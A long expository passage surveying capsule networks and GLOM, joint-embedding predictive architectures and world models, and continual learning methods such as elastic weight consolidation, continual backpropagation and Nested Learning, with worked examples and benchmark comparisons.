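Every lower capsule needs its own weight matrix for every upper capsule, so the number of weights grows very fast with image size and the number of categories. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues calculated that CapsNet's routing layer would need 1.5 million weights for MNIST, 472 million for Tiny ImageNet and 44 billion for ImageNet, about six times as many as the smallest Llama 2 model has in total. Their formulas also imply that, for 100 capsules of 16 numbers each, routing takes about 14 times as much computation as attention.

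One response was to reduce the computation each capsule needs. *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) used a 4 × 4 matrix for the pose and a separate unit for the probability that the part is present. Predicting one such matrix from another takes 16 weights, compared with 256 for vectors of 16 numbers. Ahmed and Torresani replaced the repeated rounds of routing with a single step of attention, followed by a switch that turns each connection on or off. Their network scored 60.07% on ImageNet, which was still the best result for any capsule network when Mitterreiter and colleagues reviewed the field. That is about what a single copy of AlexNet scored in 2012, and lower than the 66.2% of Kerjan and colleagues' predictive coding network.

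Capsules also ran badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, though they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google used them as a case study in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019; summarised in Acolyer, 2019). The software for the specialised chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned operations, such as standard convolutions. Some compilers can generate code for new operations, but after an hour's search, one compiler's code for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than the hand-tuned version. The fastest practical option was to rebuild capsules from operations that the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

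Some researchers cite capsule networks as evidence that available hardware determines which ideas succeed. The example is weakened by the fact that small capsule networks, which fit easily on one graphics processor, did not work as intended.

### Do capsules form a hierarchy of parts?

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested this. In the intended hierarchy, a capsule is active when its part is in the image, its length does not change with viewpoint, and its routing shares link it to the right whole for that image. They trained 121 designs with one to eight routing layers. Of these, 81 were trained on MNIST digits and tested on affNIST, and 40 were trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over ten copies of one five-layer network, with 16 capsules in each layer except the last, which had ten. A capsule is "dead" if its output stays close to zero for every image.

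| Capsule layer | Dead capsules | Capsules active on an average image | Routing score / live capsules in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 4.5 / 14.9 |
| 2 | 7% | 70% | 1.7 / 7.0 |
| 3 | 56% | 35% | 1.8 / 5.9 |
| 4 | 63% | 22% | 3.8 / 10 |
| 5 (output) | 0% | 30% | None |

The routing score measures how much a capsule's choice of whole depends on the image. It is zero if the capsule divides its output among the wholes in the same way for every image. It equals the number of live capsules in the next layer if the capsule always sends its output to just one of them, and to each equally often. In the middle layers the score was below two, so a part went to much the same place regardless of the image.

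The bottom layer failed differently because every capsule in it was active for every image, so none represented a part that only some digits have. Capsule lengths also changed when the image was rotated, shifted or rescaled, even in the original 2017 design.

Capsules die when their outputs and the weights applied to them both get close to zero. A vote is a weight matrix multiplied by a capsule's output, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other, and neither can grow once both are tiny. The loss keeps the top layer's capsules alive because it acts on them directly, but it does not do this for the layers in between. In one deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead. The best affNIST accuracy fell from 88% with one or two routing layers to 83% with six, although the appeal of capsules was that they would combine parts into wholes over many levels.

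Mitterreiter and colleagues also replaced routing with fixed, equal shares. On affNIST this improved all 21 of the best routed networks, usually by three to six points, which is evidence against the 2017 claim that routing helps with new viewpoints. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but in their own figures routing matched or beat equal shares in all 21 networks listed, usually by one to three points. Some of the deeper networks with equal shares barely learned. The best network reached only 79%, slightly less than SoftHebb.

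The study covers only the 2017 form of routing, on small images. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems in the many later versions that compute shares in the same way, but they did not test them. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the routing rounds converge to a stable result, but that result could still be the same for every image.

### GLOM: a hierarchy without routing

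By then Hinton had given up on routing. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) said that capsules had taken considerable effort and had not scaled, unlike practical ideas such as transformers, "which just want to work". He attributed the problem to giving each type of part its own capsule. A capsule shared by car headlights and eyes can't determine whether the part belongs to a car or a face, but with separate capsules the network can't reuse what it has learned about round things that come in pairs.

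His replacement, GLOM, gives every location in the image a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. A location on a nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. At each step, every vector becomes a weighted average of its own previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with similar ones counting for more. Neighbouring locations that belong to the same object should therefore drift towards the same vector. On a face, all the columns would end up sharing one face vector, while at the level below, one island of columns would share a nose vector and another a mouth vector. These islands represent the hierarchy, so GLOM doesn't need to assign each capsule to a parent.

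Hinton described GLOM as an "imaginary system" and reported no experiments. Five years later, in *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) wrote that an implementation had "continued to remain elusive". Their 2024 attempt learned by copying the final layers of a large pretrained vision model, and its internal vectors collapsed towards one another when they trained it to classify images directly. They had also wrongly assumed that a transformer's layers naturally form a hierarchy of parts and wholes. They now propose that the angle between a part's vector and its whole's vector should stay fixed while both rotate, and leave the measurements to a later paper. Modi and Rawat are persisting because they think scale alone doesn't explain how people generalise to very different situations from limited experience.

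### Slots, vision transformers and a verdict

Among methods still in use, slots are the closest to capsules. In slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, a handful of vectors called slots compete over several rounds to represent the parts of an image. Each image location divides its attention among the slots, as in capsule routing. Any slot can represent any object, so a headlight and an eye no longer need separate capsules. Hinton calls slots "universal" capsules and admits that he passed over the idea when a colleague suggested it in 2019, because there is no obvious way to determine which of several identical slots should represent which object. Slot attention first worked on synthetic scenes of simple shapes. Later versions handle photographs but rely on features from a pretrained vision transformer.

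Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, do much of what capsules were designed to do, without their special parts. They cut an image into patches and treat each one as a token. Each patch keeps its own vector through every layer, so no pooling step discards its position, and attention links patches according to how well their vectors match. Nothing in the design represents pose or assigns each part to a single whole. The network learns whatever spatial relationships help, typically from very large training sets. By 2021 vision transformers had matched or passed convolutional networks on large benchmarks, according to Khondaker Tasrif Noor's *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash*.

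The mainstream mostly abandoned capsule networks rather than absorbing them. Transformers also use vectors and agreement-based connections, but did not take them from capsules, since the transformer appeared in June 2017, four months before CapsNet. Leading systems lack the distinctive features of capsules, which are explicit poses and the routing of each part to one whole. Hinton himself has also abandoned capsules, but a small group of researchers still publishes on them, so they are dormant in the strict sense.

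That group now works mainly on small datasets and on reducing computation. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes CapsNet and simplifies its routing to fit a reprogrammable chip, and *MSPCaps* (2025) proposes another routing scheme for image recognition. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsules as a building block because they do well when data is scarce. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) still uses the 2017 routing rule to identify fruit, and the largest of its four datasets has 55,244 images, less than a twentieth as many as ImageNet.

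## Joint-embedding predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the embedding of a hidden or future part of its input, rather than the pixels or words themselves. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers that a network called an encoder produces from an input. In predictive coding, layers also predict activity, but the aim is to replace backpropagation, which a JEPA still uses.

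### Leaves moving in the wind

Suppose a network learns from a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day. It sees the first few seconds and must predict what follows. The car's path is fairly predictable, but the position of each leaf is not.

A generative model predicts the pixels. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to make a pixel dark (0) or light (1). If the model must give one answer and its loss is the squared error, its best answer is 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that this averaging makes such predictions blurry. An LLM avoids the problem by giving a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible next frames to list. Modern video generators instead sample one sharp, plausible future at random. Blur is therefore no longer a strong objection to generative prediction,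 but a generator must still devote part of its capacity to unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

Contrastive learning trains a network on matching pairs, such as two moments from the same video clip, and mismatched pairs from different clips. The loss pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Since the network doesn't have to predict pixels, it has little reason to record details such as the position of each leaf. However, LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that in the worst case the number of mismatched pairs required grows exponentially with the length of the representation.

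A JEPA encodes both the visible part x and the hidden part y, then predicts one representation from the other. Its loss, which LeCun calls the energy, is

E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where s_x and s_y are the two representations, Pred is a small predictor network and D measures distance. The encoder can keep the car's position and speed and drop the leaves. The extra input z covers uncertainty that does matter. If the car reaches a fork, z can stand for "left" or "right", so the predictor gives two sensible answers instead of one that runs between the roads.

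### From Siamese networks to a complete agent

Comparing two representations goes back to 1993, when Jane Bromley, LeCun and their colleagues at Bell Labs built Siamese networks to check signatures. Two copies of one network each processed a signature, and training made the outputs similar when both were genuine and different when one was a forgery. Contrastive learning from unlabelled images became popular around 2020. That year, a DeepMind method called BYOL learned good representations without mismatched pairs.

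LeCun's 2022 paper made the JEPA the centre of a design for an autonomous agent. The design has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- **The world model**, which is the JEPA, predicts the states that would follow from possible actions.
- **The cost module** scores how bad each state is. One part is fixed by the designers and covers basic drives, similar to pain or hunger. The other, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
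- **The actor** proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** stores past and predicted states with their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The agent carries out the first action of its best plan, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control, with hand-written models, but LeCun's agent would learn its model, mostly by watching.

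For longer tasks, he proposed stacking JEPAs, with a lower one predicting details over a short time and a higher one predicting a coarser description further ahead. In his example, commuting to work breaks down into driving to the station and catching a train. Driving to the station breaks down into leaving the house, starting the car and so on, down to individual muscle movements. The higher level's "actions" are conditions that the lower level must meet.

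Much of this was a sketch. In *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), Meta AI, then LeCun's employer, listed as open questions how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory.

### Why the simple objective collapses

If training only minimises the energy, the network can reach zero loss with a representation that contains no information, a failure called representational collapse. For example, the encoder could output (1, 1) for every input and the predictor could copy it, making every prediction exactly right. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, the outputs vary but several numbers in each output repeat one another.

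A generative model that gives one prediction can't collapse this way, because its target is the real pixels, which the network can't change, whereas the network in a JEPA produces its own target.

Contrastive learning prevents collapse with its mismatched pairs. A common form of the loss is

−log [ e^(−E) / (e^(−E) + Σₖ e^(−Eₖ)) ]

where E is the energy of the matching pair and Eₖ that of the k-th mismatched pair. If every input has the same representation, all the energies are equal, and with three mismatched pairs the loss is log 4 = 1.39. If the matching pair has energy 0 and the others 5, the loss falls to 0.02. Because of the cost of mismatched pairs, most JEPA research uses other remedies.

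### Three remedies without mismatched pairs

**A slowly updated target encoder.** BYOL's remedy, which Meta's JEPAs for images and video also use, keeps two copies of the encoder. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, minimise

‖P(m, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and m tells it which positions are hidden. Ē is the second encoder, whose weights are a running average of E's. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents gradient descent from changing the target to make it easier to predict. With a typical averaging rate of 0.999, Ē moves 0.1% of the way towards E at each step, so it would cover about 63% of a fixed gap in 1,000 steps.

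This works in practice, but it makes a constant output unlikely rather than impossible, since a constant output would still give zero loss. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, add that the training losses of recent JEPAs correlate poorly with how useful the representations are, so researchers need labelled tests to check whether training is going well.

**Variance and covariance penalties.** VICReg, a 2021 method from Meta researchers and LeCun, makes collapse costly. Over a batch of images, it adds two penalties to the prediction error:

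- variance: (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)
- covariance: (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here d is the length of the representation, σⱼ is the standard deviation of its j-th number across the batch, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the i-th and j-th numbers, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Suppose a batch has four images and each representation has two numbers:

| Representations of the four images | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
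|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) for all four | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The variance and covariance penalties detect complete collapse in the first row and dimensional collapse in the second. They miss a subtler problem in the third row, where every number is either −1 or 1.

Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA constrains the whole distribution of representations to match an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. They prove that this distribution is best when nobody knows which tasks a representation will serve. Roughly, if the points spread widely in one direction and little in another, a simple classifier does worse on tasks that depend on the narrow direction.

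Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions directly would be expensive. Their regulariser, SIGReg, instead picks random directions, projects the points onto each one, and tests whether the resulting single numbers follow a bell curve. For each direction a, the penalty is

N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ e^(i t a·zₙ)

The zₙ are the N representations in the batch, w(t) is a weighting that fades for large t, and e^(−t²/2) is the value of φ for a perfect bell curve. If every representation is zero, φ(t) is 1 for all t, whereas the bell curve's value at t = 2 is 0.14, so SIGReg heavily penalises collapse. It also penalises the third row of the table, because projecting those points onto the first number gives only −1 and 1 rather than a bell curve. The total loss is λ × SIGReg + (1 − λ) × prediction error, with λ around 0.05. Training with it requires no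 second encoder or stop-gradient.

On ImageNet, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy with a simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder. On eight smaller image datasets, with all the labels available, a LeJEPA network of 304 million weights averaged 79.5%. I-JEPA, Meta's 2023 image model, averaged 78.5% with twice as many weights and three times as many passes through the training data. A variant of I-JEPA reached 80.7%. Ranking models by LeJEPA's training loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, which removes much of the need to check them with labelled data.

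The theory explains less of this success than it first appeared to. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that networks trained with LeJEPA do not reach the Gaussian. The prediction term ties the length of a representation to its direction, while an isotropic Gaussian requires the two to be independent. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls length and direction separately and does not require them to be independent. It matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Balestriero and LeCun's proof concerns the ideal target, so it can be correct even though the trained networks don't reach that target.

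### Images, then video

I-JEPA hides blocks of an image and predicts their representations from the rest. Earlier joint-embedding methods used hand-designed distortions, such as colour changes, to create two views of an image. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) showed that hiding blocks could replace these distortions. I-JEPA scored 79.3% on ImageNet. With a network of the same size, a masked autoencoder, a generative method that fills in hidden pixels, scored 77.2%.

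V-JEPA 2 did the same for video on a much larger scale. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with one billion weights on more than a million hours of video, hiding parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it for each test. The table compares V-JEPA 2 with models of similar size. Something-Something v2 tests recognition of motion, using clips of people doing things such as pushing an object from left to right.

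| Encoder | What it learned from | Something-Something v2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting representations of hidden video | 75.3% | 84.6% |
| InternVideo2 | Mainly contrastive matching of video and text | 69.7% | 85.8% |
| SigLIP2 | Contrastive matching of images and text | 49.9% | 88.0% |
| DINOv2 | Matching views of the same image | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Generating hidden pixels | 56.1% | 71.4% |

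V-JEPA 2 was clearly best on motion and slightly behind three of its rivals on still images. SigLIP2 and DINOv2 learned only from still images, so the fairest comparison on motion is with InternVideo2. The VideoMAEv2 scores come from earlier papers with a somewhat different test procedure, and all the encoders learned from different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

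To turn the encoder into a world model, Assran and colleagues trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current frame and a movement of the arm, it predicts the representation of the next frame. The robot receives a picture of the goal, tries out hundreds of movements in the model, and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's representation. It then takes a new frame and repeats the process.

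The researchers tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to the same robot data and tested in one laboratory.

| Task | Both laboratories: Octo / V-JEPA 2-AC | One laboratory: Cosmos / V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
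| Grasp a cup | 15% / 65% | 0% / 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% / 25% | 20% / 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% / 75% | Not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% / 75% | Not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% / 80% | 0% / 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% / 65% | 0% / 50% |

The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos is the best direct evidence for predicting representations instead of pixels. Although Cosmos had learned from about 20 million hours of video, it took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. But each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, and V-JEPA 2's own developers adapted Cosmos, which had no known earlier use in robot control.

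The tasks were also modest. To pick up and place an object, the robot needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the researchers tried several camera positions to find one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one movement ahead. It has working versions of LeCun's perception, world model, cost and actor modules, but no configurator, critic or hierarchy of plans.

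### World models in 2026

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder and world model together from raw pixels, using only the prediction error and a Gaussian regulariser. Its loss has one setting to tune, compared with six in the only earlier method that learned both together. The model has 15 million weights, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on large pretrained encoders.

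LeWorldModel is fast but less accurate than DINO-WM, which predicts the representations of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports planning success of 68.9% for LeWorldModel and 74.6% for DINO-WM. The UniJEPA model uses one predictor for both altered images and robot actions, and reached 75.8% at nearly LeWorldModel's speed. On ImageNet it scored 74.9%, above the contrastive method SimCLR (69.1%) but below DINOv2 (81.3%). I-JEPA scored 72.2% in the same comparison, well below its best published score, so the networks were probably not of equal size.

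The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites an experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause. Researchers examined the internal representations of several video world models and found that training to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, made them useful for choosing actions. However, generative models can also predict the future, and Cosmos works on compressed representations before it produces pixels. The two approaches therefore differ partly in degree, since a generator's representation must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture and a JEPA's need not.

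### LeCun's case against LLMs

Some of LeCun's arguments against LLMs have held up better than others. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the table in one attempt. He argues that they can do this because they already have a model of how the world works. But the teenager has also had 17 years of experience, so the comparison supports extensive training before the task, which LLMs also have. It is better evidence for learning from video than against learning by prediction.

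Dawid and LeCun also argued that LLMs know only what people have written down, and that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by acting. According to Huxiu's *世界模型：AI通往通用人工智能的新路径？* (2026) ("World models: a new path to AGI?"), a 2024 study trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, which suggests that it had no proper map of the city. The result shows that good text prediction doesn't guarantee a good world model, but a larger model trained on broader data might still learn one. Leading LLMs now also learn from images.

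Dawid and LeCun also argued in 2023 that most systems cannot reason or plan because they do a fixed amount of computation before answering. That no longer describes leading LLMs, which work through long chains of reasoning and carry out software tasks with many steps. LeCun has also argued in talks that errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, but reasoning models often correct themselves. Errors can also accumulate in world models, and Assran and colleagues list this as a reason why V-JEPA 2-AC struggles with long plans.

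The argument about the physical world has held up best, since there are still no general household robots. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not require them. "World model" is a vague term. According to Huxiu, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that it has come to stand for everything today's AI lacks, and that nobody yet knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

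*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end at a conference in July 2026. In October he and Balestriero published a study. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), it found that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. If this holds up, it is a striking result about efficiency, but it would not show that LLMs stop improving as they grow.

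Even if AI needs a world model, a JEPA is not the only way to build one. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, makes a system that generates 3D environments people can explore.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, is the largest test of the idea. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying that he dislikes the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

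In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting from fundamental research and that commercial uses could take years. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle.

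So far the results are research papers, not products, and some of the best known were published under other institutions' names. LeJEPA lists LeCun at Meta and New York University, and LeWorldModel lists him at New York University. In September Michael Rabbat, who helped lead V-JEPA 2 and is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", and he did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. World Labs has moved faster commercially, and released a system called Atlas to developers in November, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*.

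### Is it dormant?

"Dormant" describes JEPAs poorly, since the name dates only from 2022 and the idea has attracted a billion dollars in funding. Joint embedding, the older part of the idea, is already mainstream in computer vision, where DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are standard encoders. These encoders descend from Siamese networks and did not need LeCun's agent design, so their success is not evidence for that design.

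The evidence for predicting representations is stronger in video. V-JEPA 2 beat an encoder of the same size on motion, but without a comparison of training costs it is not certain that it works at scale in the strict sense. In language, no JEPA comes close to a leading LLM. JEPAs used as world models have controlled robot arms in short tasks but have not planned anything like a commute. LeCun says human-level AI needs the full agent design, with its configurator, critic and hierarchy of plans, which nobody has built. That design is dormant, though at four years old it has had much less time to succeed than capsules or spiking networks.

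## Continual learning

A system that learns a model of the world before release, through a JEPA or any other method, will later meet things its training did not cover. Continual learning would let it go on improving from them. Hassabis and Sutton both name this among the abilities that AI still lacks. But people use the term for three different abilities:

- **Updating weights during use.** The system's weights change as it works, so what it learned today affects how it behaves tomorrow.
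- **Keeping old skills.** A network that learns a new task can still do the earlier ones.
- **Remembering outside the weights.** A frozen model keeps earlier work in its context (the text it can take in at once), or writes notes and reads them later.

A system can have one of these without the others. An assistant with frozen weights can remember that a client prefers German by writing it in a file. A model retrained every night on a company's documents has its weights updated, but it may get worse at arithmetic.

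### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, and then 17 involving the number 2. After one round of training on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set correctly. Researchers call this abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting.

Learning a new task can make a network forget an old one because the same weights serve both. Suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1, and training sets the weights to (1, 0). Task B has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 3. Gradient descent on task B raises both weights equally, to (2, 1), which gives the right answer for B but changes the answer for A from 1 to 2.

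The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, but the store of old examples grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old examples. Hassabis was one of the DeepMind researchers behind it. While the network learns task B, it minimises

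L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight mattered for task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. After both tasks, the probability of a set of weights depends on how well they fit task B and how probable they were after task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated the second factor with a bell curve centered on each old weight, whose width depends on Fᵢ. In the example, the first weight has F = 1 and the second has F = 0, because task A never used it. The table compares three ways of learning task B, with λ = 1.

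| Method | Weights after task B | Answer for A (should be 1) | Answer for B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent alone | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Equally stiff springs on both weights | (1.67, 0.67) | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. Earlier methods had handled at most two such tasks, while elastic weight consolidation learned many in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, its total score stayed below 1, on a scale where 10 means at least human level in every game. With the penalty it learned several games, although the agent also had a separate module for recognising the current game and a few weights reserved for each game.

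These are small tests. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed, again on altered MNIST digits, that it greatly reduces forgetting while slightly impairing new learning. Continual learning also has practical uses at modest scale. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested several methods on five years of data from Bosch, which could not keep all its old sensor readings. The data covered 25 product configurations. The methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with other approaches.

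### Loss of plasticity

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) showed that a network can also lose the ability to learn anything new.

"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" (Dohare et al., 2024) turned ImageNet into a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

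In a second test, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five categories at a time. Beyond 40 categories it fell behind a network trained from scratch on the same categories, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. A third test used a simulated ant-like robot and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the robot's surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every trial.

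One cause of the loss of plasticity is that units come to output zero for every input. Their gradients are then also zero, so training can't revive them. In the robot test, most of the network's units ended up in this state. Several standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training:

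1. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At each step it selects a tiny fraction of the least useful units, leaving out those it replaced recently.
3. It gives those units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb the network's current output.

With a replacement rate of one in 100,000, a layer of 1,000 units would replace one unit every 100 steps. Replacing units eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on the ImageNet series. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a random element to keep learning. But in their own experiments, shrinking all the weights a little at each step, with no randomness, let the ImageNet network improve for at least 5,000 tasks. With the robot, shrinking alone made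 the weights too small for good behaviour, and continual backpropagation did better.

The tests do not show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network kept training on the old categories, so the experiment did not test for forgetting. The networks were also far smaller than LLMs, because Dohare and colleagues judged a systematic study at that size too expensive.

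### Patel's case that on-the-job learning is the main gap

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called LLMs' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to the news outlet Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that laboratories spend heavily on exercises that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

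Patel illustrates this with a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is easy to train. Patel answers that the biologist is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides. The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, since an AI laboratory might teach common skills in advance because teaching them once is cheaper. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

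His 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds a reason why more training before release may not fill the gap. Reinforcement learning works well on coding because a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical copies of the software. Nobody can run a court case or an election campaign a thousand times, so the AI would have to learn from a few slow experiences. Models trained with today's methods learn very little from each example.

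Patel's opponents expect problem-solving skills learned on repeatable tasks to carry over to unrepeatable ones. He considers this an open question. He sees a hint that transfer is limited in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into it.

### What it costs to remember

An LLM learns quickly from its context. It can follow a new convention after a few examples, whereas training usually needs far more data. Patel objects to relying on context because of the memory it takes up, and he uses Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, as an example.

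For every token in its context, the model stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers, which attention uses to look back at that token. That makes 163,840 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 320 kilobytes per token. Training, by contrast, packed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, the context uses roughly 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights. A million tokens of context would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model.

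The ratio compares storage, not useful knowledge. Weights keep a heavily compressed summary of the training text, most of which the model can't recite, while a token in context is available almost exactly. Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, because it leaves general lessons instead of a transcript. The comparison also does not apply to notes, since a token stored as text takes about 17 bits and uses the full 320 kilobytes only while it is in context.

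### Nested Learning

Google Research published Nested Learning in November 2025. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes it as an attempt to fill the gap between a transformer's attention, which adapts to every new token but keeps nothing after the conversation, and its frozen weights, which never adapt.

An earlier Google design, Titans, put a small memory network beside the main one. When something in the text is surprising, meaning that the memory network predicts it badly, a small gradient step stores it in that network's weights. The Nested Learning model, called Hope, extends this to most of the system. It replaces the ordinary small networks inside a transformer with chains of blocks that learn at different speeds:

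1. The text arrives in chunks, and each block keeps its weights fixed within a chunk.
2. At the end of a chunk, the fastest block makes one update, based on the learning signal it has gathered.
3. Slower blocks update less often, so they preserve older information.
4. Because the blocks work on one another's outputs, information in the fast blocks can gradually reach the slow ones.

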